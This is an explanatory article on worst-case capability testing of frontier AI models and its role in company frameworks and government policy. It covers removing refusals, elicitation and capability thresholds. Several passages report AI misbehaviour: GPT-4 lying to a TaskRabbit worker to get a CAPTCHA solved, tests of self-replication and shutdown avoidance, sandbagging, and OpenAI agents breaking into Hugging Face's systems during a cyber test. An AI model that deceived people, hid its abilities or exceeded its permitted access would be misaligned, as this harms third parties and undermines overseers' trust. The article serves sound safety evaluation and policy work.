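# Worst-case testing of frontier AI models before release, and its influence on government policy

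## What is worst-case capability evaluation?

Worst-case capability evaluation tests an AI model for the most harm it could help someone cause, or could cause itself. Testers set aside the model's safeguards, such as its training to refuse dangerous requests, and try hard to bring out its full abilities. They then compare the results with a capability threshold, a level of ability set in advance at which the developer or a government wants stronger precautions. AI companies run these tests before they release a new model, and outside organisations, including government bodies, run some of their own.

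The harms at issue are large. Anthropic (2023), which makes the Claude models, wrote its first policy on these harms for events on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compared twelve companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found that the dangers they most often cover are help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research.

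The tests concern frontier models, which are general-purpose models (able to write, program and answer questions on almost any subject) at or near the highest level of capability available at the time. Definitions of the frontier tend to be loose because it moves as developers build better models. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, counted a model as frontier if it came close to or exceeded the average ability of the most capable existing models and also differed from them in scale, design or mix of abilities. They included novelty because researchers understand new kinds of model less well. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) also defines the frontier by capability, with no fixed threshold for model size or training compute (the amount of calculation used in training). It adds that the boundary shifts with the tools and permissions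 people give a model. A model may therefore need to be tested again when people give it new tools.

Developers have to test for dangerous abilities because training a model on large and varied data produces skills that nobody planned and that are hard to predict. In a statement for the UK's 2023 AI safety summit, Anthropic compared this to a car industry in which each new car model had some chance of developing a dangerous power, such as sudden supersonic speed.

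### Capability, propensity, safeguards and risk

Asking whether a model is dangerous combines at least four questions, about its capability, its propensity, its safeguards and the risk it poses. Capability is what the model can do, such as finding a flaw in a program and writing code that exploits it. Propensity is what the model tends to do when it has the chance, for example whether it would break into a system that nobody asked it to touch. Safeguards are the measures that stop people from using the capability, including trained refusals, filters on requests and answers, account checks and monitoring. Risk is how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. It depends on the other three and on conditions outside the model, such as how many people want to launch cyberattacks on hospitals and how well hospitals maintain their computers.

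Shevlane and colleagues proposed separate tests for capability and propensity, and a rule of thumb for combining them. Under this rule, developers should treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it acts against its developers' intentions. Worst-case capability evaluation makes the same assumption. It measures a model's abilities without estimating how likely those abilities are to be used, so a model can get an alarming score and still pose little risk with good safeguards.

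Testing a model without safeguards may exaggerate the danger, since ordinary users never meet the model in that state. The early company policies dealt with this by testing twice. Anthropic set its threshold by a model's underlying knowledge and abilities, regardless of its safety training. If a model crossed the threshold, Anthropic required a second test in which experts attack the model with its safeguards on. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) likewise called for the same evaluations on versions of a model with and without "mitigations", its term for safeguards. Without the first test, a developer cannot tell how much the safeguards reduce the danger.

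### Three senses of "worst case"

The term "worst-case capability evaluation" covers an assumption about the attacker, a change to the model, and a standard of effort for the tester. A test that includes only one of these can give misleading results.

The attacker in a worst-case evaluation is the most capable one who might plausibly misuse the model, and deciding who is plausible takes some judgement. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues had to make that judgement for OpenAI before the company released gpt-oss (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). Because gpt-oss is an open-weight model, anyone can download its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and use them to run and alter it. The researchers assumed an adversary with technical expertise, the ability to collect specialist data on harmful tasks, and a seven-figure computing budget in US dollars. They also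 assumed that the adversary could not build a comparable model from scratch, which seems right, because an adversary who could do that would have little need of gpt-oss.

Testers remove the model's refusals. They call the result a helpful-only model because it follows all instructions, including harmful ones. Wallace and colleagues made one by training gpt-oss further and rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, and it kept its general ability.

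Testers use prompts, tools, extra computing or further training to get a model to show its full ability, a process called elicitation. In this case OpenAI's researchers used the company's best training methods, a web browser and a collection of biology data. OpenAI had already written in 2023 that it would test against the "worst known case", and the word "known" matters because researchers may later find better elicitation methods. GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step made it significantly better. Anthropic conceded in its first policy that nobody can "truly upper-bound the capabilities of generative models". A worst-case result is therefore, strictly speaking, a lower bound on ability, found by people who tried to push it as high as they could.

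A worst-case result can be very different from an ordinary benchmark score, as one of the gpt-oss tests shows. The released model scored zero on a set of biology questions that call for long written answers because it refused to answer, so the score did not measure its knowledge of biology. The version that Wallace and colleagues trained for the worst case scored above their baseline for human experts, partly because it no longer refused and partly because the extra training had made it better at biology.

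A worst-case test can also be reassuring, as other results from the same work show. Even the worst-case version did not match the experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. It beat o3, an earlier OpenAI model, on only one of OpenAI's own biology tests, and by a single point. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its danger threshold.

### Why the test comes before release

An open-weight model needs worst-case testing because its developer cannot take it back once it is released. *Beyond the binary*, a Centre for Future Generations policy paper on open-weight AI, says that such models "cannot be contained" after release and that others can train them further to get around the built-in safeguards. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), published with the models, concludes that a serious assessment has to include the ways a malicious party could feasibly modify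 the weights.

A company that keeps its weights on its own servers can still block users, tighten filters or withdraw the model. But if someone steals the weights, the company is in the same position as if it had published them. Anthropic estimated in 2023 that an attacker could almost certainly train away a model's refusals for under 1% of what the model had cost to train, so it left refusals out of the threshold. Because theft can also happen before release, METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) argued that a developer needs strong security before it builds a model that could help with biological weapons. This means looking for warning signs during training as well as at the end.

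Safeguards can also fail while the weights stay on the developer's servers. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found that sophisticated attackers got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. That figure averages over very different systems and attacks, so it does not predict how well any one model will resist attack. But it gives developers reason to find out what a model can do without its safeguards before relying on them. The same update put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. If that gap holds, a dangerous ability that first appears in a closed model will be available within about a year in a downloadable model whose safeguards can be removed.

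Governments also have a reason to want models tested before release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. Pre-release tests are one of the few ways to get evidence about a new model before it causes harm.

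### From threat model to release decision

A test score means little by itself, so developers write a frontier safety framework, which sets out the steps that connect a score to a decision. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a technical report from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes common practice. The biology tests of gpt-oss can serve as an example.

1. The developer writes a threat model, an account of who could cause which harm with the model and by what steps, usually with the help of specialists. For gpt-oss the central figure was a novice trying to make a known biological weapon.
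2. It fixes a threshold. OpenAI's "High" level for biology is the point at which a model gives novices meaningful uplift towards creating known biological threats. Uplift is how much better people do with the model than with the resources they would otherwise have.
3. Testers run an elicited test. They cannot ask a novice to build a weapon, so they use stand-ins. They may check whether a new model is weaker than one already judged safe. They may test a single skill that experts regard as a bottleneck, such as laboratory technique. Or they may simulate a long stretch of the attack, with some participants using the model and others working without it. They also have to check that a low score does not come from refusals or from sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance by the model.
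4. They compare the results with the threshold, and often with human experts and with models that people can already get. OpenAI used o3 and several open-weight rivals.
5. If the model reaches the threshold, or might, the developer adds safeguards and tests those too. With gpt-oss this step offered little, since a downloader could strip the safeguards out, and the case for release had to rest on the capability being low enough.
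6. Someone decides. At OpenAI, according to the company's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group reads one report on capabilities and another on safeguards, judges the risk that remains and makes a recommendation to the company's leadership. For gpt-oss the group concluded that even the worst-case versions did not reach the High level, and OpenAI released the model. A developer can also delay, or give access only to vetted users.
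7. The developer publishes a report, usually called a system card or model card.

The comparison in step 4 is the weakest part of this process. The threshold describes what novices could do in the world, but the results are scores on question sets, and no formula converts one into the other. Baselines help, but they have faults too. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that they had not given the rival open-weight models the same malicious training as gpt-oss, so their comparison understated what those models could do at worst. This error made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to its rivals than it was, which is safer for a developer than the opposite error.

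Several groups run these evaluations. The developer's own staff have the deepest access to the model and know the most about how it works. Outside researchers study it through whatever access the developer grants. Independent specialists, such as METR for autonomous abilities or the nonprofit SecureBio for biology, run tests that the developer may lack the expertise or impartiality to run alone. Government bodies, mainly the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test models under agreements with the companies.

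### Origins in 2023

The method took shape within about a year. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it gave early versions to ARC Evals, a team at the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, which tested whether the model could survive on its own by making money, setting up copies of itself and avoiding shutdown. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the testers connected GPT-4 to a simple program that let it run code, reason in writing and delegate work to copies of itself. They then gave it tasks such as phishing a particular person and installing a language model on a new server. They found it ineffective at replicating itself.

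The test became famous for one episode. GPT-4 messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for odd jobs, to get a CAPTCHA solved (the puzzle that websites use to keep out bots). When the worker asked whether it was a robot, it replied that it had a vision impairment. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), the researchers had supplied the TaskRabbit credentials and explicitly suggested hiring a worker, though retellings often present the scheme as the model's own. The episode is fair evidence that GPT-4 could lie convincingly, but poor evidence of what it would do unprompted. The test as a whole was also mild by the standards that developers later adopted. ARC Evals could not train the model further and never had the final version, which was better at solving problems. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* states that a reliable judgement would need both the further training and the final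 version.

In May 2023 Shevlane and 20 co-authors from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, universities and research institutes proposed the general use of such tests for dangerous capabilities to inform decisions about training, release and security. They urged governments to require outside audits of highly capable models, but also warned against trusting the results too much. Later that year the ARC Evals team named the abilities it had looked for in GPT-4 "autonomous replication and adaptation". *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) argued that measuring these abilities could guide security and monitoring.

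Company policies followed within months. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 19 September 2023. In it, Anthropic credited ARC Evals and its adviser Paul Christiano with the idea that a developer should state in advance which test results would make it pause. ARC Evals published its own account a week later. In December it became the independent nonprofit METR, and OpenAI issued its Preparedness Framework. METR did not expect voluntary commitments to be enough, so it presented such policies as a first step that companies could take quickly and as practice for the regulation it thought would have to follow. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish such policies, and by METR's count twelve companies had done so by the end of 2025. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large frontier developers to publish a framework.

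## How is a dangerous level of capability defined?

Developers define a dangerous level of capability by describing what a model would let someone do, then choose tests and pass marks as proxies for that description. They base the description on a threat model. Google DeepMind, in a passage of its framework that METR quotes, first identifies the main foreseeable paths from a model to severe harm, then sets the threshold at the smallest set of abilities a model would need to follow them. For example, if the path is a novice making a known pathogen, and novices mostly fail because they cannot tell why an experiment went wrong, the ability to watch for is laboratory troubleshooting.

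OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two capability levels for each danger. A model at the "High" level significantly increases an existing risk, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing it. A model at the "Critical" level opens an unprecedented route to severe harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place while still developing it. Severe harm means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

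### Which dangers get a threshold

OpenAI sets thresholds only for dangers that meet five criteria:

- **Plausible:** there is a causal path from the model to the harm.
- **Measurable:** tests can closely track the potential for the harm.
- **Severe:** the harm could reach the scale described above.
- **Net new:** people could not have caused it at that scale, at that cost or with that little skill using the tools of about 2021.
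- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to stop it.

The case of a novice making a known pathogen meets the criteria. A model could coach the novice through the laboratory work, testers can measure how well it coaches, an outbreak could kill thousands, and a contagious pathogen can't be recalled once it is released. The "net new" criterion needs more argument, because some experts could already make known pathogens in 2021. The risk is new because people without their training could make them too.

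The framework sets no threshold for nuclear weapons, although they could clearly cause severe harm. Much of the expertise is classified, so the company cannot fully study the danger, and it lists nuclear and radiological weapons as a subject for research. The company dropped persuasion from the framework in 2025 because it fit the criteria poorly, and now covers it in its usage rules. The criteria therefore favour dangers that a company can test, which may not be the worst ones.

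### Why the baseline has a date

"Net new" needs a fixed baseline. Suppose 2% of novices could complete a dangerous laboratory task with the tools of 2021, and each new model adds four percentage points. After six models, 26% could do it, thirteen times the original share. But a developer that compared each model only with the previous one would find a gain of four points each time, and might never declare the threshold crossed.

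The other two companies also use a fixed baseline for at least some of their thresholds. Anthropic measures a model's help with novel weapons against a world that has only the best AI models of 2023, and Google DeepMind's biology threshold uses a world without generative AI as its baseline.

A fixed baseline can overstate how much risk one release adds. If a rival's model already gives novices the same help, holding back a second model protects few people. OpenAI covers this in a separate clause on marginal risk. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own. It must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. Putting the comparison in a separate clause seems right, because competition can then affect the safeguards without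 changing the finding about what the model can do.

### The thresholds in force in late 2026

The table compares version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026), OpenAI's framework (April 2025) and version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026). Google DeepMind's biology wording comes from METR's quotation of version 3.0.

In the table, ASL-3 is Anthropic's name for a set of safeguards that includes filters on requests and answers, access controls and protection against theft of the model's weights. A zero-day exploit is a working attack on a flaw that the software's makers do not yet know about. Security Level 2+ is Google DeepMind's extension of a level defined by RAND, a US research organisation. It adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter's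 summary of the update.

| Danger | Developer and level | What the model can do | What crossing the threshold triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Anthropic, known weapons | Significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain and use weapons of catastrophic potential | ASL-3 safeguards or stronger |
| | Anthropic, novel weapons | Replace a scarce world-class specialist, so that a well-funded team could develop a weapon with effects like those of COVID-19 or worse | Safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3 over a wider range of uses, and advice to policymakers |
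| | OpenAI, High | Give novices meaningful help, compared with 2021 tools, in creating known threats | Strong security, and safeguards against misuse before release |
| | OpenAI, Critical | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or make a biological threat from start to finish without people | A halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| | Google DeepMind | Give actors with low to medium resources enough uplift to add expected harm on a severe scale | Security Level 2+ |
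| Cyberattack | Anthropic | No threshold | None |
| | OpenAI, High | Automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the finding and exploiting of useful flaws | As for biology, plus safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour in large-scale internal use |
| | OpenAI, Critical | Develop zero-day exploits for many well-defended critical systems without people, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a general goal | A halt to development, as for biology |
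| | Google DeepMind | Reach the minimum ability needed for severe harm through cyberattack | Security Level 2+ |
| AI research | Anthropic | Replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or double the pace of AI progress | Ambitious security research, logging of all critical development work, alignment assessments and outside review |
| | OpenAI, High | Have the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Strong security |
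| | OpenAI, Critical | Do the work of a superhuman research scientist, or produce a new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | A halt to development, as for biology |
| | Google DeepMind | Reach the minimum ability needed for severe harm through machine-learning research | A mitigation plan prepared in advance |

The same model could cross one company's threshold and not another's. The companies differ most on cyberattack, where OpenAI has two thresholds and Anthropic has none. For AI research, both companies look at speed, but Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of progress and OpenAI's Critical threshold is a fivefold gain. Doubling progress means making two years of gains in one. If developers normally gain a factor of nine in a year (three from more computing power times three from better methods), they would instead gain a factor of 81 (9 × 9).

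Governments use other criteria. US agencies apply a classified threshold for cyber capability under Executive Order 14409, and some laws cover developers based on computing power or revenue.

### From a sentence to a pass mark

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, shows how a company turns a threshold's wording into a number. The High threshold for biology depends on whether the model gives novices meaningful help. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI hypothesizes that a main obstacle for novices is hands-on laboratory skill, especially troubleshooting and tacit knowledge (what people learn by doing and seldom write down), so it runs four tests of that skill.

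For one of them, TroubleshootingBench, scientists with PhDs wrote out 52 procedures they had used in the laboratory. They wrote three questions about each procedure, 156 in all, and each question described a subtle mistake and the failed experiment that followed. Twelve experts took the test, and OpenAI set its pass mark at the 80th-percentile expert score, 36.4%. Astra scored 48.4%.

OpenAI then added a safety margin by also counting every refusal as a correct answer, which raised Astra's score to 63.5%. This did not change the outcome of this test, but it lifted Astra over the 80% pass mark on another. Its score on 60 multiple-choice questions about tacit knowledge and troubleshooting rose from 63.3% to 90%. Astra ended up above the mark on three of the four tests, and OpenAI treated it as High as a precaution. The company said that studies of people working in real laboratories might change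 that conclusion.

Each step requires judgement. If novices mostly fail for some other reason, such as being unable to get materials, the tests measure the wrong skill. The threshold's wording doesn't imply the 80th percentile, so that is also a choice. On a virology test in the same set, OpenAI used a mark of 31%, although the average expert scored 22.1%. The company calls such marks "indicative thresholds", and its Safety Advisory Group weighs them with other evidence.

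The Critical level relies even more on opinion. In one of its tests, the model must predict how small changes to a human protein affect the protein's function. A perfect score is 1, and Astra scored 0.40. OpenAI set the threshold at 0.60 after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it admits that setting a threshold for this task "is difficult".

Anthropic's first policy called for a safety buffer between a tested model and the danger level, equal to a sixfold increase in scale. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy, it found that it had not designed the tests in one domain to establish that buffer. It dropped the figure in October 2024 because the science of evaluation could not support a precise number. Since then it has relied on arguments about how far a model is from a threshold, which can draw on more evidence but are harder for outsiders to check.

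### When a developer can no longer rule a threshold out

A developer may be unable to show whether a model is above or below a threshold. OpenAI was in this position with Astra's cyber abilities a month before release. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out the Critical level. It tightened security, paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements, and began to monitor every use of the model as an agent (a system that carries out tasks with tools).

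More tests removed the doubt. Experts ran Astra against a well-defended browser and operating system, and it found previously unknown flaws in them and built working attacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, rated the model Critical, the first time the company had given that rating. OpenAI judged the new safeguards sufficient and released the model two days later.

The framework calls for OpenAI to halt development at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. In practice, OpenAI halted only part of its development. It had already paused some training for two weeks after its AI agents, during a cyber test, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It held back its largest planned training run until 28 August but continued smaller runs under stricter controls. The threshold caused costly delays, but OpenAI was still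 working out the safeguards when it had a model that needed them. In April 2025, it had expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, still described the update as a plan.

Anthropic met the same difficulty with AI research. In February 2026 it decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold then in force, but found that ruling out a crossing was increasingly difficult and took more subjective judgement than it liked. It published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway, much as it had activated ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4 in 2025 without being sure that the model needed them. This approach gives some models precautions they do not need, but proof of danger may come only after release.

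### How firmly the frameworks bind a company

Because so much is left to judgement, it matters how far a framework limits what the company that wrote it can decide. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored twelve companies' frameworks in December 2025. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs its own decisions.

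Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 54%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and most scored near zero on looking for dangers not yet identified. Many frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, so an outsider cannot easily tell whether a company has kept its word.

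The exact percentages are less reliable than the pattern. SaferAI's researchers scored the frameworks against an ideal that some of them had helped to write, and they acknowledge that the scoring is partly subjective. They also scored written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it promises. Their finding about vague language is easier to check because anyone can read the frameworks.

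Anthropic loosened its central promise two months later. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* of 2025 had allowed it to deploy a model only if the model was far enough from the thresholds or the required safeguards were in place. Version 3.0, of February 2026, separates what the company plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic no longer commits to following the recommendations if other developers don't. It reasons that if careful developers pause while others go ahead, the least careful ones set the pace. It still promises to delay a model that crosses its AI research threshold if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, or if all the competitors that will soon have one have strong safety measures that Anthropic has yet to match.

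The same rewrite added a requirement that Anthropic publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months and, in some cases, have outside experts review it. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by researchers at the AI policy institute GovAI, concludes that being honest about constraints is better than retaining commitments that a company will not follow. It also raises the concern that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

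In July 2026 Anthropic also narrowed its AI research threshold. The threshold is no longer crossed if AI tools greatly speed up research but other factors slow it down enough that the overall pace of progress stays the same. Anthropic explained that it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

Google DeepMind, by contrast, tightened its requirements. Google DeepMind (2025) had said it aimed to address risks in proportion to their severity, and in April 2026 it added "Tracked Capability Levels", which trigger assessment and mitigation before a model reaches the main threshold. It also raised its security standard for misuse risks to Level 2+. OpenAI tightened its safeguards before updating its written framework. By August 2026 it required monitoring that used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work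 being monitored, and it planned to add its new safeguards to the framework because the risks of developing and testing models inside the company had grown.

### A shared limit measured by perplexity

Each of these thresholds applies to one company and one danger. Companies could instead agree on a single limit to their models' general ability and require adequate safeguards before any model exceeds it. Perplexity is one possible measure of that ability.

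Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, before each word or part of a word, assigns a probability to what comes next. Perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the words that actually followed. If it gave three words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/64, the geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. A lower score is better, and 1 is perfect.

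A limit on perplexity would avoid some of the difficulties of the current thresholds, because companies could calculate perplexity on the same text without recruiting virologists or guessing where novices get stuck. But the limit would not be based on a threat model, so someone would still have to judge which score is dangerous.

Perplexity also might not reflect some abilities that worst-case tests measure. Developers often train a model further by reinforcement learning, which rewards success at tasks. This can make the model better at finding software flaws without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so a company could stay within the limit while its model became more dangerous.

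## How do testers find the most a model can do?

To find the most a model can do, testers remove its refusals, give it tools and computing time, train it further and pair it with experts. These methods, called elicitation, heavily affect the score. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as using five to twenty times more training compute would have. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, cites METR's finding that on some tasks changing the elicitation mattered much more than changing the model version. The same model can therefore fall below a capability threshold in one test and above it in another.

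The methods also stand for different attackers. Anyone can improve a prompt, but only someone who holds a model's weights can retrain it.

### Removing refusals

Most worst-case tests start with a helpful-only model. In its elicitation guidelines, METR (2024) classes refusals as "spurious" failures, meaning failures that have little to do with ability and that a little training can fix.

How much this training adds depends on the subject. It made a large difference to gpt-oss's results on long biology questions but none on cybersecurity tasks, because the model had never refused them. The training costs a developer little, but outside testers usually depend on the developer to supply the model. Such models also need careful containment. In the incidents of July 2026, tests of models with reduced refusals harmed third parties.

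Testing a helpful-only model most directly simulates misuse by someone who has downloaded or stolen the weights. Testers also use it to simulate a user who gets past the refusals of a model on the developer's servers. Wallace and colleagues used a helpful-only o3 this way and called it an upper bound, which seems right because a real user would also face filters and account checks.

### Prompts, tools and agent software

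Testers can prompt a model to plan before it acts, or to break a task into parts. This requires little beyond the researchers' time, though a prompt that works for one model often fails with another. Testers using this method assume the attacker is a patient user, and AISI notes that such users differ in how well they can write prompts and judge the answers.

Testers give the model tools so that it can act, usually a command line, a way to run programs and access to the web. These tools are cheap and widely available, so they too represent what an ordinary user could have. Browsing accounted for much of gpt-oss's improvement in biology. In cybersecurity, the model did not try to browse in 74% of cases, and browsing helped it make progress in only 4%. Web access can also spoil a test, because the model may find published solutions. OpenAI blocked sites that carried such solutions, along with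 pages that contained the answers or most of the challenges' names.

A scaffold, or agent software, is the program around the model that runs its commands, returns the results and keeps track of a long task. Because a model can only take in a limited amount of text at once, many scaffolds replace the earlier part of the work with a summary. More elaborate ones have several copies of the model criticise each other's work. A good scaffold lets a model continue tasks where it would otherwise lose track, but building one takes skilled programmers. Testing with one therefore shows what a capable group could do with the model, though less skilled people could use the same scaffold if someone published it.

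### Repeated attempts

An attacker who fails can often try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

Each attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, so all of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, and the formula subtracts that from 1. Suppose a model finds a working exploit 30% of the time. Ten attempts all fail with probability 0.7^10, or about 3%, so the chance of at least one success is about 97%. Ten attempts cost up to ten times as much as one.

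Attempts are not independent when the same obstacle makes them all fail. Suppose a model always solves three tasks out of ten and never solves the other seven, because it lacks some knowledge they require. Its average success rate is also 30%, but after ten attempts at every task it has still solved only three.

Wallace and colleagues allowed for this by replacing *k* with *k*^α, where α reflects how closely the attempts are correlated. If α is 1, the formula is unchanged. If α is 0.5, ten attempts are worth about three independent ones, and the 97% in the example falls to about 68%. They fitted this curve to gpt-oss's results on professional-level capture-the-flag tasks, in which the solver exploits a weakness to retrieve a hidden string, and estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per task to reach a 75% success rate.

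Some attackers could make 367 attempts, such as someone searching a private copy of open-source code for flaws, who can fail as often as they like. But failed attempts on a live network may alert the defenders, and OpenAI's researchers thought that needing so many attempts would probably deter an attacker who wanted to stay hidden.

Repeated attempts also help only if the attacker can tell which one worked. An attacker can check an exploit by running it, but a novice with ten different laboratory protocols may have no way to pick the right one. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study from AISI, measured the effect on a set of hard academic questions. Letting models resubmit answers raised their scores by 25.2 percentage points when the testers told them whether each answer was right, and by 9.3 points when they did not. Even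 the 9.3-point gain overstates the benefit, because a model got credit if any of its answers was correct. For biology, OpenAI's researchers tried taking the most common of several answers, which needs no outside check, and found no improvement.

### Token budgets

Testers can also let a model work longer on a single attempt. Language models process text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and testers usually cap the number a model may use. Until late 2025, raising the cap in cyber tests did little except increase the cost, because many models got stuck early.

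AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026 with the security firm Irregular, found that models, starting with those of November 2025, could make good use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same amount, so each further gain of that size took twice as many tokens as the one before.

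These budgets are still affordable. At 50 million tokens, an average run cost about $10, and the most expensive cost less than $60. At $10 a run, running each of the 71 tasks in AISI's capture-the-flag suite five times would cost $3,550 per model. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results on simulated attacks by up to 59%, and that the operator needed no particular technical sophistication to do this. Testing with a large token budget therefore simulates an attacker who has money but isn't necessarily an expert.

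If testers give a model too few tokens, they will underestimate what it can do, starting with the longest tasks. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in July 2026, a model uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour-long task and billions on a week of work. The token budget therefore has a large effect on a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. At a success rate of 80%, AISI put the time horizon of the best models on its cyber tasks at roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million.

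The budget also affects how fast models seem to be improving. For models released over the previous year, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at the larger budget, because newer models gain more from extra tokens. A government that always tested with the same small budget would see slower progress than a well-funded attacker would.

Larger token budgets help much more on some tasks than on others. McFadyen and colleagues found that a tenfold increase added 11.7 points on a set of advanced mathematics problems, while going from 16,000 to 10 million tokens added only 0.3 points on a set of medical questions. AISI suggests that extra computing helps most where a model can check its own work, for instance by running code. If that is right, budgets matter more for cyber tests than for written biology tests, where the model cannot run an experiment to check its answers.

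Testers must also decide whether to use a budget on one long attempt or several short ones. When McFadyen and colleagues divided the same budget among ten attempts, average success on the academic questions rose from 41.7% to 60.6%. On the mathematics problems it rose only from 62.5% to 65.3%, and the three newest models did worse than with one long attempt.

### Further training and human experts

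Further training can strengthen skills that a model has only weakly. Testers use it to simulate a well-resourced attacker who has the model's weights, like the one OpenAI assumed for gpt-oss. METR recommends at least enough training for the model to follow instructions and use tools reliably, since otherwise a low score may only reflect trouble with those basics.

Human experts can supply a missing step, notice the model's mistakes and judge whether its answer would work. They play the role of a specialist, perhaps in a state laboratory or a criminal group, who uses the model as an assistant. The Frontier Model Forum reports that expert-led tests take longer than automated ones but can probe complex scenarios more deeply. Expert-led tests also make it harder to tell how much the model contributed to a success, unless similar experts attempt the task without it.

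Hints are a small dose of the same help. In OpenAI's simulated networks, neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed a single scenario without them.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

In August 2025 Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI combined several of these methods in malicious fine-tuning, their term for training a model to be as capable as possible at something dangerous. Developers of earlier open-weight models had typically reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests. The OpenAI researchers instead wanted to know how dangerous a determined attacker could make gpt-oss after downloading it.

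The testers of gpt-oss chose biology and cybersecurity, two of the three dangers that OpenAI's framework tracks. They left out the third, AI self-improvement, because gpt-oss was far from the framework's High level and a little more training seemed unlikely to change that.

For biology, OpenAI trained gpt-oss to browse the web while it reasoned, using public and internal question sets. Early experiments showed that the model was weakest at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, so OpenAI had o3 insert errors into protocols from the internet and trained gpt-oss to find them. For cybersecurity, OpenAI trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges and reserved professional-level challenges for the final test.

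The testers compared the results with o3 and with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. OpenAI had rated o3 below High but was already treating a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology.

The biology training improved gpt-oss on many tests, but the model still did not beat o3 on most of them. Compared with the three other open-weight models, it was roughly level with Kimi K2 on tacit knowledge, slightly better than DeepSeek R1 at finding errors in protocols, and clearly better than all three at troubleshooting experiments. On four outside tests from SecureBio, it averaged about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 with browsing.

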